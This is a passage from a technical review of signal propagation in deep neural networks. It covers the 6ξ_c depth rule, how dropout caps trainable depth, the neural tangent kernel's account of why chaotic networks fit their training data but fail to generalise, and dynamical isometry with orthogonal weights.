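| Chaotic | 1.103 | 22 | 130 | × 17,500 |

By the 6ξ_c rule, the chaotic network in the last row should still train at 100 layers, even though its gradients explode. In the ordered phase, the depth scale of the gradients equals ξ_c, so we cannot tell from experiments there which of the two sets the maximum trainable depth.

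### Dropout as a test

*Dropout*, a common technique against overfitting, can tell them apart. At each training step it switches off every neuron with some probability and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. Let ρ be the probability of keeping a neuron. (Schoenholz and colleagues call ρ the dropout rate, but their ρ = 0.99 means that 1% of the neurons are off.)

For the size of a single signal, dropout is equivalent to replacing σ_w² with σ_w²/ρ. Slightly smaller weights compensate for this, so the gradients can still keep their size at any depth. Correlations behave differently, because dropout makes a new random selection of neurons for every input. Even two copies of the same input no longer match after one layer. Their correlation drops to

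1 − ((1 − ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ²] / q*

This is below 1 for any amount of dropout, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ_c is finite everywhere.

The effect is large. If 1% of the neurons in the critical erf network are switched off, and σ_w² is reduced by 1% so that the gradients neither grow nor shrink, the formulas above show c* falling from 1 to 0.78 and ξ_c from infinity to about 14 layers. This makes 6ξ_c about 84. With 6% of the neurons off, 6ξ_c is about 35.

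Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 1%, 2% and 6% of the neurons switched off. Even 1% limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, whereas these networks should train at any depth near the edge if gradient size set the limit. ξ_c predicted the trainable region well in all three cases. This is their best evidence for ξ_c, because the theory predicted a new effect without further adjustment.

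Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, worked out how the cap depends on the amount of dropout. Let h be the correlation that two copies of an input lose in one layer. At the edge of chaos, ξ_c is proportional to h^(−1/2) for smooth activation functions and to h^(−1/3) for those with a kink, such as ReLU. Dividing h by 100 therefore multiplies ξ_c by 10 for tanh but by less than 5 for ReLU. The exponents differ because two nearly identical signals can fall on opposite sides of the kink, so that ReLU passes one and sets the other to zero. Fernandez Sarmiento also tried concentrating dropout in the layers near the input while keeping the average amount the same. This improved results most consistently in fully connected networks, and less in transformers.

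### ReLU networks with noise

Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU because its signal size may have no fixed point. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to ReLU networks with random noise in every layer.

Adding noise to the outputs rules out a critical initialisation. At σ_w² = 2, where ReLU would otherwise preserve the signal, each layer adds a constant amount to q, so the signal grows with depth. If the outputs are instead multiplied by random factors with mean 1 and mean square μ₂, the signal can still keep its size, at σ_w² = 2/μ₂ and σ_b² = 0. For dropout, μ₂ = 1/ρ, so the weight variance should be σ_w² = 2ρ. Dropping half the neurons (ρ = 1/2) gives σ_w² = 1, which is the Glorot rule. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why that amount of dropout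 worked well in early networks.

The corrected weights do not preserve the correlations between inputs. The slope at the fixed point is (1/μ₂)(1/2 + arcsin(c*)/π), which gives a correlation depth scale ξ_c of about 2.3 layers when 10% of the neurons are off and 0.8 layers when half are. Multiplying by 6 gives maximum trainable depths of about 14 and 5 layers.

In training runs of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pretorius and colleagues found that depth and noise did limit performance. But the 6ξ_c line followed the loss on held-out data more closely than the training loss, which is odd for a rule about trainability. They also conclude that the gradients vanish in these networks, but their formula seems incomplete because it omits the noise that multiplies the error signal during backpropagation. Fernandez Sarmiento includes this factor for dropout, where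 it cancels the 1/μ₂ and the gradients keep their size.

### How firm is the limit?

Schoenholz and colleagues read the number 6 off a plot rather than deriving it, and remarked that it would be interesting to know why it works. Three years later, *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues, 2019) still called it ad hoc and "as yet unexplained".

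A bigger problem is that accuracy after a fixed number of steps cannot distinguish networks that learn slowly from networks that cannot learn. Schoenholz and colleagues saw no obvious dependence on training time, but *Opening the Black Box* (Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger, 2024) describes the boundary on the chaotic side as highly sensitive to it.

Trainability also depends on the learning rate. Philipp found that strongly chaotic networks reach full training accuracy if the rate is very small, and Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed to him that they had not tried such rates. He also trained strongly ordered networks, although this took high numerical precision and changes to the training procedure, such as removing the part of the output that all inputs share. The claim that very deep networks train only near the edge of chaos therefore describes ordinary training at ordinary learning rates,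 but is too strong in general.

ξ_c is infinite everywhere on the edge, so the rule cannot identify the best point along it. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons on MNIST at many points along the edge. With a learning rate of about 0.001, accuracy was high up to σ_w² ≈ 2.5 and then dropped. With smaller learning rates, the drop came at larger σ_w². They attribute the drop to saturation, as more neurons sit in the flat parts of tanh. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) describes points on the edge as poorly trainable except where σ_b² is very small. Since the drop moves with the learning rate, how trainable these points are must depend on how the network is trained. Bukva and colleagues note that they are measuring efficiency, and that the differences might disappear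 with unlimited training.

An infinite ξ_c also doesn't show how quickly c approaches 1, which depends on the activation function. At the edge, 1 − c falls as 1/l for smooth functions but as 1/l² for ReLU, according to Fernandez Sarmiento. At these rates, 1 − c after 100 layers is roughly 0.06 in the critical erf network and 0.004 in a ReLU network under the He rule.

The initial weight variance seems to matter much less when networks are well within the depth limit. For the 2019 study, Pretorius and colleagues trained 12,320 ReLU networks with at most 20 layers. They drew 1,120 designs at random, varying the dataset, width, depth, dropout, optimiser and learning rate, and trained each design from eleven different weight variances. Only the extreme variances did clearly worse, and the two largest lowered both training accuracy after 100 epochs and best test accuracy by about 1.1 standard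 deviations.

I would not read too much into this result. The weight variance has no effect on correlations in a ReLU network without biases, so the experiment hardly tests ξ_c. The standard deviation also covers all the designs, on four datasets ranging from easy to hard, so even a noticeable loss of accuracy could be small by comparison.

### Does anything actually get lost?

So far, "information" and "signal" have meant the correlation between two inputs. Philipp objects that the literature never properly defined signal propagation, and that correlation is a poor substitute for it. Adding the same constant vector to every input makes the inputs more correlated but no harder to tell apart.

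He showed this with five-layer ReLU networks that use *batch normalisation*, a step that subtracts each neuron's average over a batch of examples. He shifted all the inputs by a random vector, whose size he varied, and kept the first layer's weights fixed during training. The shift changed the correlation between the inputs but not the test error. The usual argument treats a large change in correlation between the input and the output as a bad sign.

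In a tanh network with layers of equal width, every layer is almost certainly invertible, because tanh has an inverse and a random square matrix almost certainly has one too. With perfect arithmetic, one could recover every input exactly from any layer, even deep in the ordered phase. Strictly, no information is lost, so the theory needs another reason why correlations should matter for learning.

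The best reply I know of comes from Combette and colleagues, who ask whether the correlation at the output of an infinitely wide network still depends on the correlation at the input as depth goes to infinity. They show that this dependence can persist only at a single critical point, which for tanh is the start of the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. Further along the edge, correlations still approach 1, but slowly.

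Combette and colleagues then connect correlation to training through the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), the matrix that describes how a small training step on one input changes the output on another. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, the NTK stays fixed during training and determines what the network learns quickly or slowly. They prove that at the critical point, as the depth grows, the NTK becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of output correlations. If the outputs for all inputs are almost perfectly correlated, the entries of the NTK are therefore nearly equal. A step on one input then moves the outputs for all inputs together, and the network can learn the differences between them only very slowly.

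The theorem answers the criticism of vagueness only for infinitely wide networks whose activation function has a second derivative of zero at the origin, like tanh or sine. It doesn't cover batch normalisation, so it doesn't resolve Philipp's counterexample.

### Reconstructing the input

Thurn and colleagues measure how much of the input they can recover from each layer of an untrained tanh network. For each layer, they train a small one-layer network to reproduce the layer's input from its output, which takes only one epoch. They then chain these decoders to reconstruct an image from any layer and compare it with the original.

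The reconstruction is necessary because two layers can hold the same information in different forms. Thurn and colleagues give the example of the word HELLO, written once as positions in the alphabet and once as computer character codes. Comparing the numbers directly would show a difference, although both sets encode the same word.

The *relative entropy* Σ p ln(p/q) measures how much two pictures differ, where p and q are their pixel values, scaled to add up to 1 and treated as probabilities. It is zero if the pictures match. Away from the edge of chaos, it rises with depth and levels off at some layer, after which the decoders produce much the same blur for every input. The prediction is that networks deeper than this cutoff won't train.

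In 100-layer networks on MNIST with σ_b² = 0.05, the cutoff located the critical point well, judging by the accuracy of networks trained for up to 200 epochs. The rest of the curve is weaker evidence because Thurn and colleagues chose the threshold for how flat counts as level, 0.005, to best match the trained networks. This choice hardly affected the estimated critical point, but it did affect the boundary on the chaotic side.

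Thurn and colleagues also used a steadier measure, the spread of each pixel's value across 100 reconstructions. A pixel with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), which becomes very negative when all the reconstructions look alike. In networks with 200 layers, the average entropy over all pixels fell to about −18 in the ordered phase but only to about −13 in the chaotic phase. Near σ_w² = 1.76 it hardly changed with depth. Chaotic networks therefore keep a little information about the input, and they suggest that very long training can use it. That would explain why the boundary on the chaotic side moves with training time. Feeding the networks white noise instead of digits gave much the same map, which supports the view that the limit comes from the network and not from the data.

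On MNIST the prediction took about 29 seconds, as long as three epochs of ordinary training. Thurn and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which the critical region became visible after 300 epochs, and conclude that their method is a hundred times faster. For a wide, plain tanh network, however, computing ξ_c takes only a few numerical integrals and no training. Reconstruction is more useful where no such formula is available. It predicted a best weight variance of around 1.3 for a residual network with 50 blocks and showed a similar critical region in a convolutional network, but Thurn and colleagues say they have demonstrated the method's effectiveness only for fully connected networks.

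## Why chaotic networks can fit their data and still fail

The maximum trainable depth depends much more on training time and learning rate in the chaotic phase than in the ordered phase. In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020) explained this difference by separating a very wide and deep network's ability to fit its training data from its ability to generalise to new inputs. They found that deep ordered networks cannot fit the data in a reasonable time. Deep chaotic networks fit it easily, but their outputs on new inputs are useless.

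### The neural tangent kernel

Take a network with a single output F(x) and the loss ½ Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where the yᵢ are the correct answers on the training inputs xᵢ. One step of gradient descent changes each weight θ by −η Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∂F(xᵢ)/∂θ. Adding up the effects of all these small changes gives the change in the output on any input x:

ΔF(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂F(x)/∂θ)(∂F(x′)/∂θ)

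Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the previous section. Each of its entries measures how much the gradients for two inputs overlap, and the entry for an input with itself is the squared length of that input's gradient.

In an ordinary network, Θ changes whenever the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network Θ has the same value for every random draw of the weights and keeps that value throughout training. (This requires writing each weight as σ_w/√N times a standard Gaussian variable and training that variable.) One can then calculate the whole course of training in advance.

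For m training inputs, Θ is an m × m matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the training set that shrinks without changing shape. With a small learning rate, the share of pattern i that remains after t steps is

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. As with the quadratic loss, training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ_max. At that rate, the slowest pattern takes about κ/2 steps to shrink by a factor of e, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. A lower rate slows every pattern down and a higher one diverges, so tuning the learning rate cannot compensate for a large κ. Xiao and colleagues therefore use κ as their measure of trainability. (Others have since used it to rank architectures.)

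In a deep network, the matrix has an almost uniform structure. Every input has nearly the same entry A with itself, and any two different inputs have nearly the same entry B. The eigenvalue is A + (m − 1)B for the pattern in which all errors are equal, and A − B for every pattern whose errors add up to zero. This gives

κ = (A + (m − 1)B) / (A − B)

If B is almost as large as A, the outputs for all images move together and κ is very large. If B is close to zero, the network can adjust its output on each image separately, and all errors fall at the same speed.

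### How the kernel changes with depth

Suppose all inputs start with signal size q*. Let f be the correlation map from the earlier sections and cˡ the correlation of two inputs in layer l. The two entries then follow the recursions

Aˡ⁺¹ = q* + χ₁ Aˡ

Bˡ⁺¹ = q* cˡ⁺¹ + f′(cˡ) Bˡ

In each line, the first term comes from the new layer's weights. The second comes from the weights of all lower layers, whose influence passes through the new layer.

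In the ordered phase, A and B both converge to q*/(1 − χ₁), because the correlation tends to 1 and the slope f′ tends to χ₁. The difference between them shrinks roughly as l χ₁ˡ, so the condition number κ grows exponentially with depth.

At the edge of chaos, every layer adds q* to A, so A = l q*. B grows more slowly. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, 1 − c falls as 1/l, so the slope f′(c) is close to 1 − 2/l. Substituting B = α l q* into the recursion gives α = 1 − 2α, so α = 1/3. A is then three times as large as B, and κ tends to (m + 2)/2 as depth grows. For ReLU under the He rule, the slope is close to 1 − 3/l, so α = 1/4 and κ tends to (m + 3)/3.

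In the chaotic phase, A grows exponentially, as χ₁ˡ, while B converges to q*c*/(1 − f′(c*)) because f′(c*) is below 1. B/A therefore goes to zero and κ goes to 1, its best possible value.

The table shows how much the three erf networks differ when the recursions are applied 50 times to 1,000 training inputs, any two of which start with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the number of training steps the slowest error pattern takes to shrink by a factor of e at a tenth of the maximum learning rate.

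| Network | χ₁ | B/A | κ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.882 | 0.99 | 90,000 | 450,000 |
| Critical | 1 | 0.35 | 550 | 2,700 |
| Chaotic | 1.103 | 0.002 | 3 | 16 |

More depth widens the gap. At 100 layers, κ is about 1.003 in the chaotic network and keeps growing exponentially in the ordered one.

### Predictions on new inputs

Training eventually brings an infinitely wide network's outputs on the training inputs to the correct answers Y. Its outputs on new inputs, averaged over the random starting weights, become

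Θ(new, train) Θ(train, train)⁻¹ Y

Xiao and colleagues call the product of the two matrices the *mean predictor*. The inverse determines how strongly training must adjust the network for each training input, and the first matrix determines how these adjustments carry over to the new inputs.

With a single training input, the formula reduces to B/A times that input's label. If the label is 1, the chaotic network in the table learns to output 1 on that input, but training changes its output on the other input by only 0.002. The network therefore behaves on new inputs almost as it did before training. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) gives the full formula, which includes the network's random starting output on the new input. That random output does not shrink with depth, so it outweighs a small learned change.

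Suppose there are many training inputs, half labelled +1 and half labelled −1. If a new input had the same entry B with every training input, the contributions would cancel and the mean prediction would be zero. Any useful prediction therefore has to come from small differences among the B entries.

In the chaotic phase these differences shrink roughly as l f′(c*)ˡ, while A, by which the inverse matrix divides, grows as χ₁ˡ. Predictions on new inputs therefore decay as l (f′(c*)/χ₁)ˡ. Leaving aside the slowly varying factor l, this gives a depth scale for generalisation:

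ξ_* = −1 / ln(f′(c*)/χ₁)

For the chaotic erf network, f′(c*)/χ₁ is 0.955/1.103 ≈ 0.866, so ξ_* is about 7 layers, while its correlation depth scale ξ_c is about 22 layers. By the 6ξ_c rule, this network should train at up to 130 layers, but at that depth the factor l × 0.866ˡ is only about one millionth. Each layer also multiplies the correlation between two inputs' error signals by the same 0.866, as the previous section showed.

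In the ordered phase, however, the inverse divides by A − B, which shrinks at the same rate as the differences among the B entries. The two effects cancel, so the mean prediction converges to a value that still depends on the data. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect ordered networks to generalise whenever they can be trained. At the edge of chaos, predictions decay only as 1/l. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this slow decay is why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers can still generalise.

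### An analogy with bell curves

A simpler kernel makes the two failures easier to picture. The *radial-basis kernel* depends only on the distance between two inputs:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / h)

Each training input has a bell-shaped region of influence around it, and h sets the width of the bell. Xiao and colleagues let h grow as 2ˡ to imitate the ordered phase and shrink as 1/l to imitate the chaotic phase.

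If two training inputs are at distance 1 and l = 10, the wide bells have h = 1,024 and the kernel between the inputs is 0.999. Each input influences the other almost as much as itself, and κ is about 2,000. Training takes a very long time to fit different labels to the two inputs, although the fitted function will vary smoothly between them. The narrow bells have h = 0.1, and the kernel is 0.00005. Fitting both labels is easy because the bells do not overlap, but the fitted function is zero almost everywhere else.

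Xiao and colleagues compare deep chaotic networks to hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated codes. Such a network can store a label for each training image, but this doesn't help it classify a slightly different image.

### The experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on convolutional networks of finite width, using 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10. They trained one network for each combination of 20 weight variances and 20 depths, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 256 images. They set each network's learning rate to a tenth of the theoretical maximum, 2/λ_max.

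Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was only about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as networks became deeper. The depth at which it fell followed ξ_c, and the depth at which chaotic networks stopped generalising followed ξ_*.

They also varied the bias variance across nine values from 0.2 to 1.8, testing 1,000 combinations of weight variance and depth at each. The two depth scales matched the resulting accuracies throughout. This check is weaker than the first because they calculated the accuracies from the infinite-width formula instead of training networks. It shows that the depth scales are good approximations within the theory.

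*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found much the same pattern. Ordered networks quickly became untrainable as depth increased, whereas the kernel in the chaotic phase was well conditioned at every depth. Even shallow chaotic networks generalised poorly if they were wide. Networks near the edge of chaos generalised better than chaotic ones and still trained when they were deep.

### Why the earlier experiments missed this

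Schoenholz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that deep networks train only near the edge of chaos. The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement on the chaotic side, because a rate that works near the edge can easily be far too large for a deep chaotic network. According to the theory, the largest usable rate hardly changes with depth in the ordered phase, falls in inverse proportion to depth at the edge, and falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase. In the chaotic erf network, going from 100 to 200 layers reduces it by a factor of about 17,500. Schoenholz and colleagues reduced the rate only tenfold for networks deeper than about 200 layers.

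The ordered side of their result survives. There the largest usable rate is not especially small, but κ is enormous.

Xiao and colleagues tested the maximum learning rate separately, on ten-layer networks with different weight variances. They report that training failed above twice the theoretical maximum, "as predicted". That result conflicts with their formula for the maximum, 2/λ_max, which already includes the factor of 2. Either the wording is a slip or the networks trained at up to twice the theoretical maximum. How the limit changes with weight variance matters more here than its exact value.

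Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) had already reported evidence against the earlier conclusion in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*. They trained networks with 51 layers of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10, and chose a separate learning rate for each layer because exploding gradients make the lower layers more sensitive than the upper ones. In a chaotic tanh network with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals in each layer to mean 0 and variance 1, training error was 17.5% with the best single learning rate and 1.92% with separate rates. In a chaotic network with SELU, an activation function designed to keep signals at a steady size, it fell from 1.78% to 0.24%. The lowest training errors for the three architectures on the edge of chaos were between 16% and 21%, and separate learning rates made these networks worse.

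Xiao and colleagues credit this work with showing that such networks train but do not generalise. At least in its revised version, the paper reports only training errors, so it supports the claim about training but not the one about generalisation.

Philipp and colleagues also doubted that these networks used much of their depth. They argued that exploding gradients force the lower layers to take very small steps, so these layers stay close to their starting functions. To test this, they replaced the lower layers of trained networks with linear approximations around the starting weights. This reduced the layer-normalised tanh network from 51 layers to an effective 15, yet the reduced network still had a much lower error than a full 51-layer tanh network with batch normalisation, whose error was 12.31%. A chaotic network can therefore reach a low training error while most of its layers do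 little more than apply a random transformation to the input.

### Pooling, dropout and skip connections

Convolutional networks process an image at many positions, then either keep the positions separate (flattening) or average over them (pooling) to produce the final output. With flattening, the NTK of a very deep convolutional network becomes almost identical to that of a fully connected one, so the advantage of convolutions for images disappears with depth.

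Pooling, which averages over d positions, makes the predictions of deep chaotic networks about d times larger. Since these predictions decay exponentially with depth, the increase offsets only about ξ_* ln d extra layers. In the ordered phase and at the edge of chaos, pooling makes κ about d times larger. Flattening therefore beat pooling by a large margin at some depths in the ordered phase, although people usually expect pooling to do better.

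Dropout in the last hidden layer increases A but leaves B unchanged, which keeps κ finite even in the ordered phase. For the ordered erf network with 1,000 training inputs, the formula gives a limit of about 4,100 for κ when dropout turns off 20% of the neurons in that layer. This is consistent with the earlier result that dropout limits trainable depth, because that result was for dropout in every layer.

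Skip connections (the residual connections of the first section) do not improve κ. In a ReLU network they make every entry of the NTK grow exponentially, but κ still tends to (m + 3)/3. Adding layer normalisation slows the growth from exponential to linear but leaves the limit of κ unchanged.

### How far the fixed kernel can be trusted

All of these predictions assume that the NTK stays fixed during training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* lists four requirements for this: infinitely wide layers, an infinitesimal learning rate, infinite training time and weights that stay close to their initial values.

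According to the same 2025 paper, the last condition is essential because the derivation replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks often break the assumption because they are too narrow, use large learning rates or scale their weights differently.

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a network with a fixed kernel "does not learn features", meaning that its hidden layers represent the inputs in almost the same way after training as before. Training can improve its predictions on new inputs only through gradient overlap that already existed at initialisation. A network whose kernel changes during training might create useful overlap where there was none. The theory cannot rule this out, and the CIFAR-10 experiment does not settle it either, because its small learning rates help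 to keep the kernel fixed.

Depth makes the assumption harder to satisfy. In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) studied ReLU and related activation functions at the edge of chaos and found that layer widths have to grow quadratically with depth for the NTK of a finite network to match the infinite-width one. The hundredth layer would then be 10,000 times as wide as the first. For networks with shortcut connections, *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) proves that a related kernel stays constant during training if the width grows faster than the square of the depth. Few real networks have such proportions. When the width is sufficient, the theory gives precise results. In a companion paper, Terjék and González-Sánchez derived tight bounds on the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel for deep networks at the edge of chaos.

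In the ordered phase, the change in the NTK during training tends to zero as depth increases, according to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022). *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) reports that, in simulations of ReLU networks with 200 neurons per layer, one finite-width correction followed a stable power law in depth at the critical weight variance but was unstable away from it. Predictions for deep chaotic networks of ordinary width are therefore less secure than those for ordered networks.

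St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the fixed-kernel theory is less restrictive than it seems. They show that the predictions of very wide ReLU networks can still depend on the data at large depth if training stops early and the depth is limited according to how similar the training inputs are. The depth limit is of the order of 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two similar training inputs after the first layers, which gives around 10 layers for ρ = 0.99 and 100 for ρ = 0.9999. Larger datasets contain pairs that are more similar, so they allow deeper networks, but the result assumes that the width is far greater than the depth.

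They also dispute the claim that these networks learn no features. Each neuron may hardly change, but the changes can add up across a wide layer. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved from its starting values. The total distance was 4.9 with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10.6 with 30,000. But the largest change in a single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, when in theory it should vanish as the width increases. These networks may therefore have been too narrow to show what happens in the infinite-width limit.

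## The singular values of the Jacobian and the speed of learning

At the edge of chaos, squared gradients keep their size on average, but the change in size can differ greatly between directions. For example, a layer that doubles the squared length of a signal along half of all directions and erases the signal along the other half has a χ₁ of exactly 1.

The Jacobian J of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It maps a small sphere of input changes to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes divided by the sphere's radius. Backpropagation essentially applies the transpose of J, which has the same singular values, so they also measure how much each component of the error signal grows or shrinks as it travels back through the network.

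At infinite width, the mean of the squared singular values is χ₁ᴸ, so setting χ₁ = 1 fixes only this mean. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1, so that every small change and every error signal roughly keeps its length. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) introduced the term with a slightly looser definition, in which as many singular values as possible should lie in a narrow range around some constant of order 1.

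### Deep linear networks

Without activation functions, J is the product of the weight matrices. Training such a linear network is still a nonlinear problem because the output depends on products of weights.

Gaussian weights with variance 1/N preserve the length of a typical vector. With these weights, the squared singular values of one wide layer lie between 0 and 4, with mean 1 and variance 1. For a product of L layers, the variance is L and the largest squared singular value is (L+1)ᴸ⁺¹/Lᴸ, or roughly 2.7L. With 100 layers, the largest is about 273 and most of the others are close to zero. A typical vector keeps its length only because the network greatly amplifies a few of its components and shrinks the rest almost to zero.

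An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal, so a linear network with orthogonal weights has perfect isometry at any depth.

A chain with one neuron per layer shows why this affects the speed of learning. If every weight equals a, the chain multiplies its input by u = aᴸ. Let the target be s and the loss ½(s − u)². Gradient descent changes each weight by η aᴸ⁻¹(s − u), and the L small changes together move u by about

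Δu = η L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

If u starts near 1, this is close to ηL(s − u). The curvature of the loss there is about L, so the largest stable learning rate is proportional to 1/L. The two factors of L cancel, so learning takes about the same number of steps at any depth. If u starts at 0.001, the power of u makes the first steps of a very deep chain about a million times smaller.

Saxe and colleagues showed that a wide linear network behaves like many such chains side by side if the singular directions of successive layers line up. In a deep Gaussian network most singular values are tiny, so most directions start out like the slow chain.

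They tested this on MNIST with linear networks of up to 100 layers and 1,000 neurons per layer, using the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error grew with depth when the initial weights were Gaussian, but stayed about the same when they were random orthogonal, even though nothing forced the layers to align. The difference was modest at around six layers, which may be why earlier work had seen little benefit.

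### Multiplying random matrices

In a nonlinear network, each layer also multiplies by the slopes of its activation function. Write D for the diagonal matrix of these slopes φ′. Then

J = Dᴸ Wᴸ ⋯ D² W² D¹ W¹

where the superscripts number the layers. The singular values of this product are not the products of the factors' singular values, because the long axis of one layer's ellipsoid rarely lines up with the long axis of the next. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, solved the problem with free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with large random matrices whose axes are oriented at random to each other. Their method has four steps.

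1. For each factor, take the averages m₁, m₂, … of the first, second and higher powers of its squared singular values, and collect them in the function M(z) = m₁/z + m₂/z² + …
2. Invert M and form the *S-transform*, S(z) = (1 + z) / (z M⁻¹(z)).
3. Multiply the S-transforms of all the factors. The result is the S-transform of J.
4. Undo the first two steps to recover the distribution of the squared singular values of J.

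The third step makes the calculation possible because it turns a product of matrices into a product of ordinary functions. Calculating the variance doesn't require the last step. If the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance v, then S(z) = 1 − vz + …, and multiplying such expressions adds the variances.

ReLU and hard-tanh are the simplest activation functions for this purpose. Hard-tanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to −1 or 1. Both functions have only the slopes 0 and 1. Let p be the share of neurons in their linear range, where the slope is 1. Then D² has M(z) = p/(z − 1) and S(z) = (1 + z)/(p + z). The weights contribute a factor of 1/σ_w² if they are orthogonal (scaled by σ_w) and 1/(σ_w²(1 + z)) if they are Gaussian.

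Since χ₁ = σ_w² p, the edge of chaos requires σ_w² = 1/p. The S-transform of J is then

- ((1 + z)/(1 + z/p))ᴸ for orthogonal weights, with variance (1 − p)L/p;
- (1/(1 + z/p))ᴸ for Gaussian weights, with variance L/p.

### Why ReLU fails where hard-tanh succeeds

Because p cannot exceed 1, Gaussian weights always give a variance of at least L. No choice of σ_w and σ_b prevents this.

With orthogonal weights, the variance at a given depth L depends only on p. For ReLU, p is 1/2 whatever the size of the signal, so the variance is L, as bad as for a linear network with Gaussian weights. Each layer, like the one at the start of this section, erases half of all directions and doubles the squared length along the others.

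For hard-tanh, p = erf(1/√(2q*)), which approaches 1 as the signal gets smaller. Moving along the edge of chaos towards σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0 therefore brings q* towards zero and puts nearly all neurons in their linear range. Pennington and colleagues propose p ≈ 1 − 1/L for a network of L layers, which gives a variance of about 1 and a largest singular value of about 1.65. For 200 layers, this means p = 0.995, q* ≈ 0.13 and σ_w² ≈ 1.005. An orthogonal ReLU network of the same depth has a largest singular value of about 23.

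This choice only works up to a certain depth. If q* stays at 0.13 while the network gets deeper, the variance grows in proportion to L again, so the starting weights have to be tuned to the depth.

Smooth activation functions behave in much the same way. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, give the general variance for orthogonal weights at the edge of chaos:

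L (E[φ′⁴] / E[φ′²]² − 1)

Gaussian weights add L to the variance. For the critical erf network of the earlier sections, with q* = 1/2, the variance is 0.34L with orthogonal weights and 1.34L with Gaussian ones. When q* is small, the bracket is about 8q*² for both erf and tanh, so with orthogonal weights q* only has to shrink as 1/√L to keep the variance constant.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To see whether isometry matters for training, Pennington and colleagues compared three kinds of network at or very near the edge of chaos, each with orthogonal and with Gaussian weights. The formula above gives these variances for the squared singular values at the depth they used, 200 layers:

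| Network | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.05 | 0.9 | 201 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | 98 | 298 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 200 | 400 |

If isometry determines the speed of learning, orthogonal weights should help a lot in the first row and much less in the other two.

The networks had 400 neurons per layer and were trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, with batches of 1,000 images. The four optimisers were plain stochastic gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. For each combination of network and optimiser, the experiment used a fine grid of learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000 and averaged the results over 30 random initialisations. The tuning was much more careful than in the trainability experiments of 2016.

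The prediction held with all four optimisers. In the first network, orthogonal weights clearly beat Gaussian ones, and the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Orthogonal weights made little difference in the other networks. The orthogonal tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks.

The difference in learning speed between the tanh and ReLU networks is weaker evidence for isometry than its size suggests, because the networks also differ in how well they keep inputs apart. According to the correlation maps in the earlier sections, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.55 after 200 layers in the first tanh network, and about 0.999 in the ReLU network. Making q* small improves both isometry and the separation of inputs, so either could explain the faster learning.

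Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights in the same tanh network avoids this problem, since both have the same correlation map at infinite width. But Guillen and Gerken (2026) point out in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that both also have the same NTK at infinite width. The infinite-width kernel therefore cannot explain why one trains faster. With 200 layers of only 400 neurons each, part of the advantage may come from smaller random fluctuations at finite width.

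In a second experiment, Pennington and colleagues measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks with q* = 0.025 needed to reach 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As the depth L increased, the best learning rate fell as 1/L and the number of steps grew as √L, so a network four times as deep needed twice as many steps, each taking about four times as much computation. At a fixed depth of 200, a smaller q* allowed a larger learning rate and so faster training. Since guessing gives 10% accuracy, the 25% threshold covers only the beginning of learning.

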